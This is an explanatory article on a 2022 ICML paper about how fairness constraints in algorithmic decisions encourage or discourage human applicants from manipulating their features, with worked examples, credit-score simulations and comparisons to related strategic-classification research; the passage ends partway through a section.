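# Mingyan Liu and co-authors on how fairness rules encourage or discourage gaming of algorithmic decisions

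## What does the paper ask, and how does its model of cheating work?

Colleges, employers and lenders use algorithms to sort applicants, and applicants who know roughly what an algorithm rewards can change their data to suit it. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects respond in this way. Algorithmic fairness, a separate field, studies rules that favour one social group over another and constraints meant to correct this. In *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022) combine both problems in one mathematical model. They ask how a fairness constraint affects people's incentive to cheat, and how fairness is affected when the decision maker anticipates cheating.

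Suppose a college admits everyone who reaches a certain mark on an entrance exam. A student who has not mastered the material can sit the exam and probably fail, or can pay someone who has mastered it to sit it instead. The stand-in raises the student's score but leaves the student no better prepared. Manipulation, or gaming, here means changing one's observable features in this way without changing one's true qualification. Whether the student pays depends on the price and on how much the stand-in improves the odds of admission, which in turn depends on the pass mark. A fairness constraint moves pass marks, so it also changes how many people find cheating worth the money. In this model, that number can rise or fall.

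### The authors and the project behind the paper

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. Xueru Zhang, the first and corresponding author, and Parinaz Naghizadeh were at Ohio State University. Mohammad Mahdi Khalili was at Yahoo and also affiliated with Ohio State, and Kun Jin and Mingyan Liu were at the University of Michigan. Liu is listed last, a position that in engineering often goes to a senior member of the team. The theorems are the joint work of all five, and the paper does not attribute any of them to Liu alone.

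Liu is an electrical engineer who works on game theory and incentives, and she became Michigan's dean of engineering in May 2026. In an interview that summer with University of Michigan Engineering (2026), she described part of her research as designing incentives that induce "more socially desirable behaviors". Her remarks on fairness date mostly from 2021, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon funded a project called "Fairness in Machine Learning with Human in the Loop". NSF paid $625,000 of the $1 million grant and Amazon paid the rest, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Computer scientist Yang Liu wins $1M grant for research on fairness* (2021). Yang Liu led the project from Santa Cruz, Mingyan Liu led the Michigan part, and Naghizadeh led the Ohio State part. This grant funded the 2022 paper. The paper's acknowledgments list NSF award IIS-2040800, and NSF's abstract for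 that award matches the one printed under the project's name in Purdue University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021).

In the University of Michigan's *Fairer AI for long-term equity* (2021), Liu said that researchers had a lot to learn "if we want solutions that achieve equity in the long-term". In the university's *Equity and Fairness* (2021), she traced bias to developers often having plenty of data on some groups and little on others. The product then works less well for the underrepresented groups, and she said "this can be very dangerous". Neither remark is about cheating. The paper is also narrower than the project's stated aim, since its game runs for a single round and doesn't model the long term.

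### What a cheater buys

Much of the literature starts from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016), which models a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. Contestant sees the rule and may then replace the true features with others. A cost function assigns a cost to every such change. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other responds after seeing it.

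With costs of this kind, an applicant just below the line will cross it, deserving or not, because the move costs little. An applicant far below will not move, because the move would cost more than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues proved that for one special class of costs, which they call separable, the best classifier is always a threshold. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, point out that under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features must cost nothing in at least one direction, which they consider unrealistic.

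Zhang and colleagues keep the Stackelberg game but drop the assumption that the cost of cheating depends on how much the features change. A student who hires a stand-in for an exam has no honest score to compare against, so nobody can know, before or after the exam, how many points the stand-in added. The cost therefore can't be based on that number. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), a later paper that builds on this framework, gives the same reason for setting aside the older cost functions.

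In the model, each person knows their cost of cheating, C, before deciding whether to cheat, and C doesn't depend on the resulting score. The cost varies from person to person, and the decision maker sees only its distribution in each group. The outcome of cheating is random, because even a good stand-in can perform badly. But applicants know from past experience roughly how scores are distributed among prepared and unprepared people.

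The model relies mainly on the assumption that a cheater's features come from the same distribution as a qualified person's. Zhang and colleagues call this imitation and take the idea from research on social learning, in which people pick up behaviour by copying others. The assumption implies that only unqualified people cheat, because a qualified student who hired a stand-in would be paying to replace one draw from the qualified distribution with another from the same distribution.

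The exam fits this assumption well, and so does a loan applicant who borrows the identity of someone creditworthy. Some other cases that Zhang and colleagues mention fit less neatly. An athlete who dopes or a job applicant who pads a résumé starts with a real record and improves it somewhat, so an honest feature does exist, and the cheater may not end up looking like someone who is qualified.

### From a pass mark to a cheating rate

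These assumptions are enough to work out how many people cheat at any given pass mark. Call the mark θ, and write F(θ | qualified) for the share of qualified people who score below it and F(θ | unqualified) for the share of unqualified people who do. An unqualified student who sits the exam honestly gets in with probability 1 − F(θ | unqualified). With a stand-in, the probability is 1 − F(θ | qualified). The difference is the manipulation benefit:

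Δ(θ) = F(θ | unqualified) − F(θ | qualified)

Zhang and colleagues set the value of being accepted at 1, which means that costs are in units of that value. The student then cheats whenever C is no larger than Δ(θ). If F_C is the cumulative distribution of costs, so that F_C(z) is the share of people whose cost is z or less, the share of unqualified people who cheat is

manipulation probability = F_C(Δ(θ))

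All unqualified members of a group face the same Δ, because none of them knows what score they would have got. They differ only in their cost of cheating. Unlike in the older model, an applicant's distance from the line doesn't affect whether they cheat.

The manipulation probability has a single peak, and nearly everything that follows depends on where that peak is. When the pass mark is very low, almost everyone gets in honestly, so a stand-in adds little. When it is very high, the stand-in fails too. The slope of Δ at θ equals the density of unqualified scores there minus the density of qualified scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that the ratio of the qualified density to the unqualified density rises steadily with the score (the monotone likelihood ratio property). The two densities therefore cross exactly once, at a point they call x*. The unqualified density is larger below x* and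 smaller above it, so Δ rises until x* and then falls. Since F_C never decreases as its argument grows, the manipulation probability rises and falls with Δ and is also highest at x*.

By that argument, where cheating is most tempting does not depend on how many people in the group are qualified, how large the group is, or what the decision maker stands to gain. Those quantities do affect where the decision maker wants to put the threshold.

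We can put numbers on the curve with an example of our own. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 5, with a mean of 5 for qualified people and −5 for unqualified people, and the cost of cheating is uniform between 0 and 1. (Zhang and colleagues use the same score distributions in some of their simulations, but with other costs.) F_C(Δ) is then equal to Δ, so the cheating rate equals the manipulation benefit.

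| Pass mark θ | Unqualified, honest: chance of acceptance | Unqualified, with stand-in: chance of acceptance | Share of unqualified who cheat | Share of all unqualified accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 47.7% | 72.8% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 15.7% | 2.6% |

Cheating peaks at about 68% when the mark is 0, where the densities cross. It falls to 48% at a mark of 5 and to 16% at a mark of 10. A mark of −5 also reduces it to 48%, but because half of the unqualified applicants then get in without help. A high mark deters cheating but also keeps out qualified applicants, who have the same odds of admission as a stand-in. At a mark of 10, the college rejects 84% of them.

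How many unqualified applicants cheat also depends on the cost of cheating. If costs fall to between 0 and 0.5, all of them cheat at a mark of 0, 95% at a mark of 5, and 31% at a mark of 10.

### What the decision maker wants

The decision maker accepts or rejects people from two groups, a and b, which differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. Each group has its own score distributions, distribution of cheating costs, and qualification rate α, the share of its members who are qualified. The decision maker gains u+ by accepting a qualified person, loses u− by accepting an unqualified one, and gains or loses nothing by rejecting someone.

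If the decision maker accepted a whole group, the average result per person would be αu+ − (1 − α)u−. This is positive when α exceeds

δ = u− / (u− + u+)

Zhang and colleagues call a group majority-qualified when its α is above δ and majority-unqualified when it is below. The names are slightly misleading, because δ equals one half only when u+ and u− are equal. In the US credit-score data they use for their tests, 57% of Hispanic borrowers repay. If a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan brings in, this group is majority-qualified. If a default costs twice as much, δ rises to two thirds and the same group becomes majority-unqualified.

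The cut-off δ also determines the best rule for a decision maker who ignores cheating, which is to accept anyone whose probability of being qualified, given their features, is at least δ. Under the likelihood-ratio assumption, a higher score always means a higher probability, so this rule amounts to a pass mark on the score. The pass mark generally differs between groups, because the same score implies a lower probability of being qualified in a group where fewer people are qualified. When applicants have many features, the decision maker can in principle convert them into a probability of being qualified and set a threshold on that.

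Zhang and colleagues let the marks differ by group under a fairness constraint as well, because separate marks can satisfy the constraint exactly. They study demographic parity, which requires the decision maker to accept both groups at equal rates, and equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified members of each group.

When they apply demographic parity, they calculate acceptance rates from the original features, as if nobody cheated. This makes no difference for equal opportunity, which concerns only qualified people, who never cheat, but it can make a large difference for demographic parity. Suppose two groups have the score distributions above, half of each group is qualified, and the pass mark is 5 for both. On the original features, both groups have an acceptance rate of 26%, so parity holds exactly. But if cheating costs run from 0 to 1 in one group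 and from 0 to 0.5 in the other, the college actually admits 38% of the first group and 49% of the second. A result about demographic parity in this model is therefore about parity before cheating, and may not hold for actual admission rates.

The decision maker's remaining choice is whether to take cheating into account. Zhang and colleagues call a policy strategic if it does and non-strategic if it does not. A non-strategic decision maker picks the marks that would be best in an honest world, and applicants then cheat anyway. A strategic one subtracts the expected damage first. In a group where a share 1 − α is unqualified, a fraction F_C(Δ(θ)) of those people cheat, each cheater's chance of acceptance goes up by Δ(θ), and each wrong acceptance costs u−. The expected loss per member of the group is thus

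u− (1 − α) · Δ(θ) · F_C(Δ(θ))

Either kind of decision maker may work with or without a fairness constraint, which gives four policies to compare: non-strategic, non-strategic fair, strategic, and strategic fair. This comparison was new in 2022. According to the authors, three of the earlier papers with deterministic costs examined whether gaming hurts some social groups more than others, but none studied the effect of imposing a fairness constraint.

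### What the model leaves out

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. In their model, a person is either qualified or unqualified and either cheats or does not, with no choice of which features to fake or how. In reality, qualified people may also have reason to cheat, and cheating may improve someone's features only partly. To allow for partial improvement, they sketch an extension with a series of progressively better feature distributions, in which a cheater can move to a better distribution at a cost specific to it. The 2022 model is the version with only two distributions. It also doesn't let people choose to study harder, an option that later models add.

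The model also makes a more demanding assumption, that a strategic decision maker knows the exact distribution of cheating costs in each group, F_C, which is needed to compute the expected loss above. Real colleges and lenders are unlikely to know these distributions. The authors found no real-world data on manipulation costs for their experiments and had to assume uniform or beta distributions (the latter a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1). In the example, with a pass mark of 5, a college that believes costs run up to 1 when they really stop at 0.5 expects 48% of its unqualified applicants to cheat, but 95% do.

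## What happens when the decision maker foresees the cheating?

A decision maker who expects applicants to cheat can choose the pass mark with their response in mind. Without a fairness constraint, it can do this for each group separately, by choosing the mark θ that maximises

U(θ) = Û(θ) − u−(1 − α) · Δ(θ) · F_C(Δ(θ))

U(θ) is the average profit per member of the group. Û(θ) is the profit the same mark would bring if nobody cheated, which is u+ for every qualified person who passes minus u− for every unqualified person who passes honestly. The difference between the two is the expected loss from cheating described in the previous section. A non-strategic decision maker chooses the mark that maximises Û(θ) but earns only U(θ).

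### Why the pass mark moves away from the peak of cheating

Theorem 5.3 of Zhang and colleagues shows which way foresight moves the mark. The mark that would be best in an honest world is at the single peak of Û, the score where the density of qualified people is u−(1 − α)/(u+α) times the density of unqualified people. This ratio is above 1 in a majority-unqualified group, so the honest-world mark lies above x*, the score where the two densities are equal and cheating is most common. In a majority-qualified group, it lies below x*.

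A decision maker who foresees cheating moves the mark from the peak of Û further away from x*. A small move from the peak barely reduces honest-world profit, because Û is flat there. Moving away from x* reduces the loss from cheating by more, because fewer people cheat and each cheater gains less. The decision maker keeps moving the mark until a further step would give up more honest-world profit than it saves. A step towards x* would lower honest-world profit and increase the loss from cheating.

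The decision maker could also move the mark to the other side of x*. Every mark below x* has a counterpart above it with the same Δ, and so the same cheating rate and the same loss from cheating. Since Δ is the gap between the shares of unqualified and qualified people who score below the mark, moving from the lower mark to its counterpart turns away the same additional share of each. In a majority-unqualified group, the average member brings a loss, so the higher mark is always better. In a majority-qualified group, the lower mark is always better.

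So foresight raises the mark for a majority-unqualified group and lowers it for a majority-qualified one, and cheating falls in both. The only exception is a group whose α equals δ. Without cheating, that group's mark would be x*, and the decision maker may have no reason to change it.

The example from the previous section shows how large the move can be. The score distributions are the same, and cheating costs again run from 0 to 1. Both u+ and u− equal 1, so δ is one half, and 40% of one group and 60% of the other are qualified.

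| | 40% qualified, no foresight | 40% qualified, foresight | 60% qualified, no foresight | 60% qualified, foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 1.0 | 7.2 | −1.0 | −5.2 |
| Share of unqualified who cheat | 67% | 32% | 67% | 46% |
| Acceptance rate, qualified | 79% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Acceptance rate, unqualified (including cheaters) | 57% | 11% | 67% | 73% |
| Profit per applicant | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

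In the 40% group, a college that ignores cheating expects to make 0.25 per applicant but loses 0.03. A college that foresees the cheating makes a small profit, but does so by rejecting most qualified applicants. In the 60% group, the college that foresees cheating sets a pass mark of −5.2, at which more than half of unqualified applicants pass without cheating. Cheating therefore falls, but a larger share of unqualified applicants get in.

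### How many peaks the profit curve has

To prove the theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume that each further rise in the benefit of manipulation does at least as much damage as the last. When the benefit is z, the loss is Ψ(z) = u−(1 − α) · z · F_C(z). They call its slope, Ψ′(z), the marginal manipulation gain, and assume that it never decreases as z goes from 0 to the largest benefit any mark can offer.

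When costs are uniform between 0 and c, the slope is 2u−(1 − α)z/c, which rises steadily while z is below c. Once z exceeds c, everyone is already cheating and the slope drops by half, so the assumption can fail when cheating costs are very low. The argument above about the direction of the move still holds, because it needs only a loss that grows with the benefit. The stronger assumption is needed to say how many peaks U can have and where they are.

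U can have several peaks because it is the difference between two single-peaked curves. If cheating does enough damage around x*, it creates a dip in the profit curve, with a smaller peak on the far side. This can happen only when the largest value of Ψ′ exceeds both u+α and u−(1 − α). In the 40% group, the largest value is 0.82, which exceeds both 0.4 and 0.6. Profit there has a minor peak at a mark of about −4, dips slightly near −2, and then climbs to the main peak at 7.2. A college that started from a very low mark and adjusted it in small steps could get stuck at −4, where it loses 0.04 per applicant. In the 60% group, the largest value is 0.55, which is below 0.6, so profit has only one peak.

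### Foresight and the gap between groups

The two groups in the example have the same score distributions and cheating costs, and differ only in the share of members who are qualified, which is 60% in one and 40% in the other. A qualified applicant's chance of admission is 10 percentage points higher in the 60% group if the decision maker doesn't foresee the cheating, and 65 points higher if the decision maker does.

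Theorem 5.4 generalises this. Suppose one group is majority-qualified, and the other is majority-unqualified and already has the lower acceptance rate when the decision maker ignores cheating. A decision maker who foresees cheating then lowers the mark for the first group and raises it for the second, so the gap must widen. This holds for equal opportunity and demographic parity, whichever group finds cheating easier. Zhang and colleagues drew 40 random pairs of qualification rates and found a wider gap every time, though this mainly confirms the algebra.

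They measure demographic parity on the original features, so their gap in overall acceptance leaves out everyone who gets in by cheating. In the example, foresight widens this gap from 23 to 66 points. The gap in actual admissions widens from 14 to 68 points. It starts smaller because a college that ignores cheating admits many cheaters from the 40% group, which brings the groups' admission rates closer together. Neither gap accounts for what people spend on cheating. According to *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), researchers in this field typically apply group fairness constraints to the predictions after manipulation, so results about demographic parity from different papers may not be comparable.

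If both groups are majority-unqualified, foresight raises both marks and can widen or narrow the gap. By Theorem 5.5, for any disadvantaged group, there are cheating costs for the advantaged group low enough that foresight narrows the gap, and others at which foresight reverses it. Suppose 40% of group a and 30% of group b are qualified, with the same scores and payoffs as before. Costs in group b run from 0 to 4, so three quarters of its members would never cheat, because cheating would cost them more than acceptance is worth. Only the costs in group a vary.

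| Policy and costs in group a | Acceptance rate, qualified in a | Acceptance rate, qualified in b | Gap in favour of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foresight | 78.7% | 71.8% | 7.0 points |
| Foresight, costs 0 to 4 | 74.5% | 58.8% | 15.6 points |
| Foresight, costs 0 to 2 | 60.7% | 58.8% | 1.9 points |
| Foresight, costs 0 to 1 | 33.1% | 58.8% | −25.8 points |

When cheating costs the same in both groups, foresight more than doubles the gap here. It nearly closes the gap when group a's costs are half as high, and reverses it when they are a quarter as high. In every case, foresight reduces the acceptance rate of qualified members of group b by 13 points, so the gap narrows only because qualified members of group a lose even more. Calling the narrower gap a fairness benefit would be misleading without adding that foresight makes qualified people in both groups worse off.

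### The test on credit scores

Zhang and colleagues tested both theorems on US credit scores. The data are 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003, taken from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro had processed them into score distributions and repayment rates for four racial groups. Zhang and colleagues simulated borrowers from these figures and fitted beta distributions to the scores of those who repay and those who default in each group. The repayment rate is 76% for white borrowers, 80% for Asian borrowers, 57% for Hispanic borrowers and 34% for African-American borrowers.

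These shares look low because the definition of default is broad. Milli, Miller and colleagues, who use the same data in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), explain that it covers anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. Hardt, Price and Srebro caution that the chance of default on an individual new loan is much lower, at about 2%. The figures are therefore better suited to illustration than to forecasting what a lender would do, and a different definition could change whether a group is majority-qualified or majority-unqualified.

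In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues set the lender's loss from a default equal to its gain from a repaid loan, which makes African-American borrowers the only group in which most people are unqualified. They first assume that cheating costs follow the same beta distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0.83, and then lower the mean to 0.63 for African-American borrowers only. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates among people who would repay.

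| Group compared with African-American borrowers | No foresight | Foresight, equal costs | Foresight, lower costs for African-American borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.136 | 0.355 | 0.556 |
| Hispanic | 0.034 | 0.292 | 0.493 |
| Asian | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.533 |

Foresight widens the gap in every row, as Theorem 5.4 requires. Lower costs for African-American borrowers then widen it by another 0.20 in each row, because the lender raises their mark but not the other group's. The demographic-parity gap between white and African-American borrowers also grows at each step, from 0.449 to 0.611 and then to 0.680.

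The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed costs. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the beta distributions with uniform ones, under which many more people have low cheating costs. The equal-opportunity gap between white and African-American borrowers was then 0.743 when both groups had the same cost distribution, and 0.871 when the range of costs for African-American borrowers was halved. At the larger gap, the lender accepts at most 13% of the African-American borrowers who would repay. The direction of the effect follows from the theorem, but these numbers don't measure its real-world size.

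For Theorem 5.5 they compared Hispanic with African-American borrowers and assumed that a default costs the lender twice as much as a repaid loan brings in. Under that assumption, both groups are majority-unqualified. As they lowered the assumed cost of cheating for Hispanic borrowers, the gap shrank to zero and then reversed on both measures of fairness. When the lender's loss from a default equaled its gain from a repaid loan, foresight had to widen the gap between these two groups. Whether foresight can narrow the gap therefore depends partly on the lender's gains and losses.

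### Other routes to unequal harm

Two earlier papers also found that guarding against gaming can hurt disadvantaged groups, but for different reasons. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan assume that the disadvantaged group finds it harder to make the same change in features. They also assume that the decision maker must use one rule for everybody, arguing that institutions can rarely set separate rules by group, especially for legally protected groups.

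Suppose that in both groups everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 deserves acceptance. Members of the advantaged group can raise their score by up to 0.25, and members of the other group by up to 0.1. The cutoff that would sort each group perfectly is then 0.75 for the advantaged group and 0.6 for the other. Any single cutoff between these makes errors in both groups. At 0.7, for example, the decision maker wrongly accepts advantaged people with true scores between 0.45 and 0.5 and wrongly rejects disadvantaged people with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6. Hu and colleagues prove that the errors always run in these directions. They also show that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the decision maker, who changes its rule in response.

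Being able to manipulate easily is an advantage in that model, but in the credit-score test it meant African-American borrowers needed another 20 points. The results differ mainly because the model has one pass mark for everyone, while the test has one for each group. With a shared mark, people who can't easily manipulate must still clear a bar set with manipulators in mind. Separate marks let the decision maker target the group that can cheat more easily, and if most of that group is unqualified, its qualified members face the higher bar. Zhang and colleagues' results on foresight therefore apply to institutions that can treat groups differently, not to a lender that may not use race in its decisions.

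Milli and colleagues measure harm by the cost to qualified people of getting accepted, which they call the social burden. In their model, as in the other early work, larger changes cost more. They prove that an institution can improve on the accuracy of the honest-world rule only by raising its threshold, and that this always increases the burden. The burden grows faster for a group whose qualified members start with lower scores, or for whom each change costs more. In the credit data, African-American borrowers who repay tend to have lower scores than white borrowers who repay, and the difference in burden grew with the threshold at every cost level they tried. If harm is instead measured as lost utility, so that the harm to people who give up is only what they lose by being rejected, a gap remains but need not grow with the threshold.

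In that model, foreseeing manipulation never leads the decision maker to lower the threshold, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model it always does for groups in which most people are qualified. The models differ in how manipulation changes scores. When people can raise their scores only by a limited amount, stronger applicants can still score higher than weaker ones, so a higher threshold screens out the weaker ones. When cheaters draw their scores from the same distribution as qualified people, a higher threshold rejects both at the same rate. If most of the group is qualified, the decision maker can then do better by lowering the threshold until few people need to cheat.

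All three models assume that applicants know the rule. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) drops this assumption. Its applicants receive a noisy signal of how a scoring formula weighs each feature and combine it with their prior beliefs. One group can change its features more easily, and each group may start out knowing about only some of the features that count. Publishing more about the formula is guaranteed to narrow the gap in score gains for every formula only if the group that can change more easily already knows about every feature the other group knows about. If the other group is better informed, disclosure can widen the gap, because it gives the missing knowledge to the group that can act on it more easily. If both groups can change their features equally easily, full disclosure eliminates the gap.

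## When do fairness rules raise or lower cheating?

A fairness rule changes how much a group cheats by moving its pass mark. Cheating peaks when the mark is at x*, so moving the mark towards x* raises cheating and moving it away lowers it. If the mark crosses x*, cheating still rises if the new mark stops before the point on the other side where the cheating rate is the same as at the old mark, and falls if it goes past that point.

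Without a fairness rule, the pass mark for a group whose members are mostly unqualified is above its peak, the level at which cheating is highest, while the mark for a mostly qualified group is below its peak. If the less qualified group also has the lower acceptance rate, a fairness rule will usually lower that group's mark and raise the other's. Both marks then move towards their peaks, so cheating tends to rise in both groups unless a mark moves far enough past its peak.

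### One mark for two groups

Suppose the 40% and 60% groups of the running example are equally large and the college must satisfy equal opportunity. Qualified people have the same score distribution in both groups, so the college has to use the same mark for both. With the same costs and payoffs as before, its average profit per applicant is

½[(0.4 + 0.6)(1 − F(θ | qualified)) − (0.6 + 0.4)(1 − F(θ | unqualified)) − (0.6 + 0.4)Δ²] = ½Δ(1 − Δ)

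This is largest when Δ is 0.5. Half of the unqualified people in each group then cheat, up from 32% in the 40% group and 46% in the 60% group.

Two marks, 4.7 and −4.7, give a Δ of 0.5. Both bring the college 0.125 per applicant, compared with 0.18 without the rule. The higher mark admits 53% of qualified applicants and the lower one admits 97%. Without the rule, the college admitted 33% of qualified applicants in one group and 98% in the other. The cheating rate is the same at both marks, so it doesn't indicate which of these outcomes applicants get.

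### Which outcomes the theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.3 that when each group's profit curve has a single peak, a fairness rule always raises one group's acceptance cutoff and lowers the other's. If the rule raised both, the decision maker could lower both a little, keep the acceptance rates equal, and earn more from each group.

Cheating doesn't always change in opposite directions when the marks do. If only one group is majority-qualified, the theorem guarantees that cheating rises in that group and falls in the other only when that group is qualified enough and makes up enough of the population. If both groups' qualification rates are on the same side of δ, cheating rises in one group and falls in the other when one group's rate is far enough from δ. The theorem doesn't specify how far is enough or which group will cheat more.

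The first of these guarantees is easier to see with numbers. Replace the 60% group with one that is 95% qualified and supplies 95% of the applicants. Equal opportunity now puts the common mark near −8, and cheating rises from 22% to 27% in the large group. In the 40% group it falls from 32% to 27%, because that group's mark has dropped from 7.2 to a level at which 73% of unqualified applicants pass honestly. (The 40% group's profit curve has two peaks, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the mechanism is the same.)

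Theorem 6.2 shows that when profit curves have several peaks, both marks can move in the same direction. If they do, and the groups are both majority-qualified or both majority-unqualified, cheating rises in one or both groups. If the groups are on opposite sides of δ, cheating rises in one and falls in the other. These effects are certain if both marks move the same way, but the theorem shows only that they can.

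Zhang and colleagues give one example in which equal opportunity raises cheating and one in which it lowers it. In the first, 65% of group a and 60% of group b are qualified, and the rule raises cheating from 12.6% to 30.2% in group a and from 10.5% to 13.6% in group b. Their parameters imply marks of about −9 for group a and −3.5 for group b without the rule, and a common mark of about 3.3 with it. The decision maker sets the common mark above the levels at which cheating peaks in the two groups because a mark of −3.5 would lead nearly every unqualified member of group a to cheat, while a mark of −9 would admit most of the unqualified members of group b.

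This is a strange case for a fairness rule, though, because without the rule the decision maker accepts more than 99% of qualified people in both groups, with a gap of about 0.2 percentage points. To close that gap exactly, it rejects 28% of the qualified people in each group. A rule that allowed a one-point gap would not have changed the cutoffs.

In the other example, 40% of group a and 60% of group b are qualified. Both marks fall, and cheating rises from 7.1% to 16.3% in group a and drops from 8.3% to 4.4% in group b.

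A rule can also discourage cheating in both groups. Theorem 6.4 guarantees this when both groups are on the same side of δ, each has a single-peaked profit curve, one group is large enough and close enough to δ, and the score distributions satisfy a further condition. This condition ensures that matching the large group's acceptance rate moves the small group's mark past its mirror mark.

Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 4.5, with means of 2 and −2 for qualified and unqualified people in the large group, and 5 and −5 in the small one. Cheating is highest in each group when its mark is 0, and equal opportunity keeps the small group's mark 3 points above the large group's. If the large group's mark starts just below 0 and the small group's starts at −1, the rule lowers the large group's mark slightly and raises the small group's to almost 3, which moves both further from 0.

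Zhang and colleagues use these distributions to test the theorem, and cheating fell in both groups where the theorem predicted it would. But they also assume very high cheating costs, so at most about 2 in 100,000 unqualified members of the large group would cheat at any mark, and fewer than 5% in the small one. The simulation therefore confirms the direction of the effect only in a setting with very little cheating.

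The choice of fairness rule can matter too. Proposition D.3 concerns two groups that have the same score distributions, where only one group is majority-qualified. Equal opportunity can never discourage cheating in both groups, because it sets the same mark for both, and that mark would have to be so low or so high that moving it back would increase profit from both groups. Demographic parity allows different marks, so it can discourage cheating in both groups if the marks swap sides of the peak, with the majority-qualified group's mark ending up far above it and the other group's far below. The proposition proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

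### What happens with the credit scores

On the credit-score data, Zhang and colleagues compared cheating with and without each fairness rule under a wide range of assumed cheating costs. They assumed that the lender foresees cheating and loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. When both groups in a pair had the same distribution of cheating costs, a fairness rule generally encouraged cheating in one group and discouraged it in the other. For white and Asian borrowers, the two rules could have opposite effects on the same group.

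When cheating was very costly, demographic parity encouraged it among both African-American and Hispanic borrowers. Most African-American borrowers in the data default and most Hispanic borrowers repay, so the rule lowers the first group's mark and raises the second's. Each mark at first moves towards the level at which cheating in that group is most common. None of the theorems predicts a rise in both groups for a pair like this, but the running example also produces one. The amounts are small, since the fitted score distributions imply that, with costs this high, at most about 4% of African-American borrowers who would default, and at most between 1% and 2% of Hispanic ones, would cheat at any mark.

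Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing the costs of cheating uniformly from a different range for each group. When the ranges differed a lot, fairness rules encouraged cheating in the group with low costs and discouraged it in the group with high costs.

### Can a fairness rule help a lender who ignores cheating?

If a lender sets the cutoffs that would be best if nobody cheated, they are no longer best once people do, so a fairness rule that forces the lender to change them can increase its actual profit. Theorem 6.1 describes three situations in which profit from both groups could rise. All three require the marginal loss from cheating to be large at the cutoffs used under the fairness rule.

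In one situation, the majority-qualified group has the lower acceptance rate. A fairness rule then lowers that group's mark and raises the other group's, as a lender who foresaw the cheating would do anyway. Zhang and colleagues say the less qualified group is typically the disadvantaged one, so this situation should be unusual. In the other two situations, both groups are on the same side of δ, and one is so close to δ that the rule pushes that group's mark across the peak.

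They illustrate the theorem with white and Asian borrowers, 76% and 80% of whom repay, under equal opportunity.

| Cut-off δ | Profit from white borrowers, no rule | With rule | Profit from Asian borrowers, no rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.190 | −0.189 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 0.756 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.181 | 0.201 |

The gain from white borrowers, who are about 17 times as numerous in the data, is only about 0.001. In the first row, the lender also loses money on them with or without the rule, and would do better to reject them all. The example shows that the effect can occur, but it gives a lender little reason to adopt a fairness rule for profit.

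### Advice that depends on unknown costs

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their findings could help decide when to impose a fairness rule, and advise against one that worsens unfairness or encourages manipulation. To follow this advice, a lender would have to know whether a rule would have either effect, which depends on cheating costs that Zhang and colleagues had to assume. They say their results don't rely on the cost distributions they chose as illustrations. The theorems do hold for many distributions, but the answer for a particular lender can change with the costs.

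This happens easily, as the running example shows. The table changes only the upper end of the cost range and keeps the scores, group sizes and equal-opportunity rule fixed.

| Highest cost, 40% group | Highest cost, 60% group | Cheating in 40% group, before → after rule | Cheating in 60% group, before → after rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% → 50% | 46% → 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% → 63% | 46% → 31% |
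| 1 | 0.5 | 32% → 36% | 49% → 71% |

Halving costs in the 40% group changes the effect on the 60% group from a small rise in cheating to a large fall. A college that had misjudged those costs would wrongly predict whether cheating in the 60% group rises or falls.

The advice also treats more cheating as reason enough to drop a rule, which seems too strong. In Zhang and colleagues' example, 40% of one group and 60% of the other are qualified. Under the rule, cheating in the first group more than doubles, but the acceptance rate of its qualified members rises from about 66% to nearly 100%. Someone who cares about equal opportunity might well accept that trade-off.

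A decision maker may not have to drop the fairness rule to reduce manipulation. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* gives conditions under which it can reduce both manipulation and unfairness by adjusting parameters of its objective separately for each group. Under the conditions of the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), where qualified people may cheat too, a fairness constraint increases manipulation by qualified members of the advantaged group and decreases it in the disadvantaged group. The constraint can also weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve.

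### Does a fair rule stay fair once people cheat?

Because Zhang and colleagues measure demographic parity before anyone cheats, their results don't show whether acceptance rates stay equal afterward. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) study this question in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*, using the older kind of cost, which grows with the size of the change. (Yang Liu is a co-author, and the same NSF award supported both papers.) Estornell and colleagues compare a classifier trained only for accuracy with one trained for both accuracy and fairness, neither of which is designed to account for cheating. They call it a fairness reversal when, after people respond, the gap between groups is at least as large under the fair classifier as under the ordinary one.

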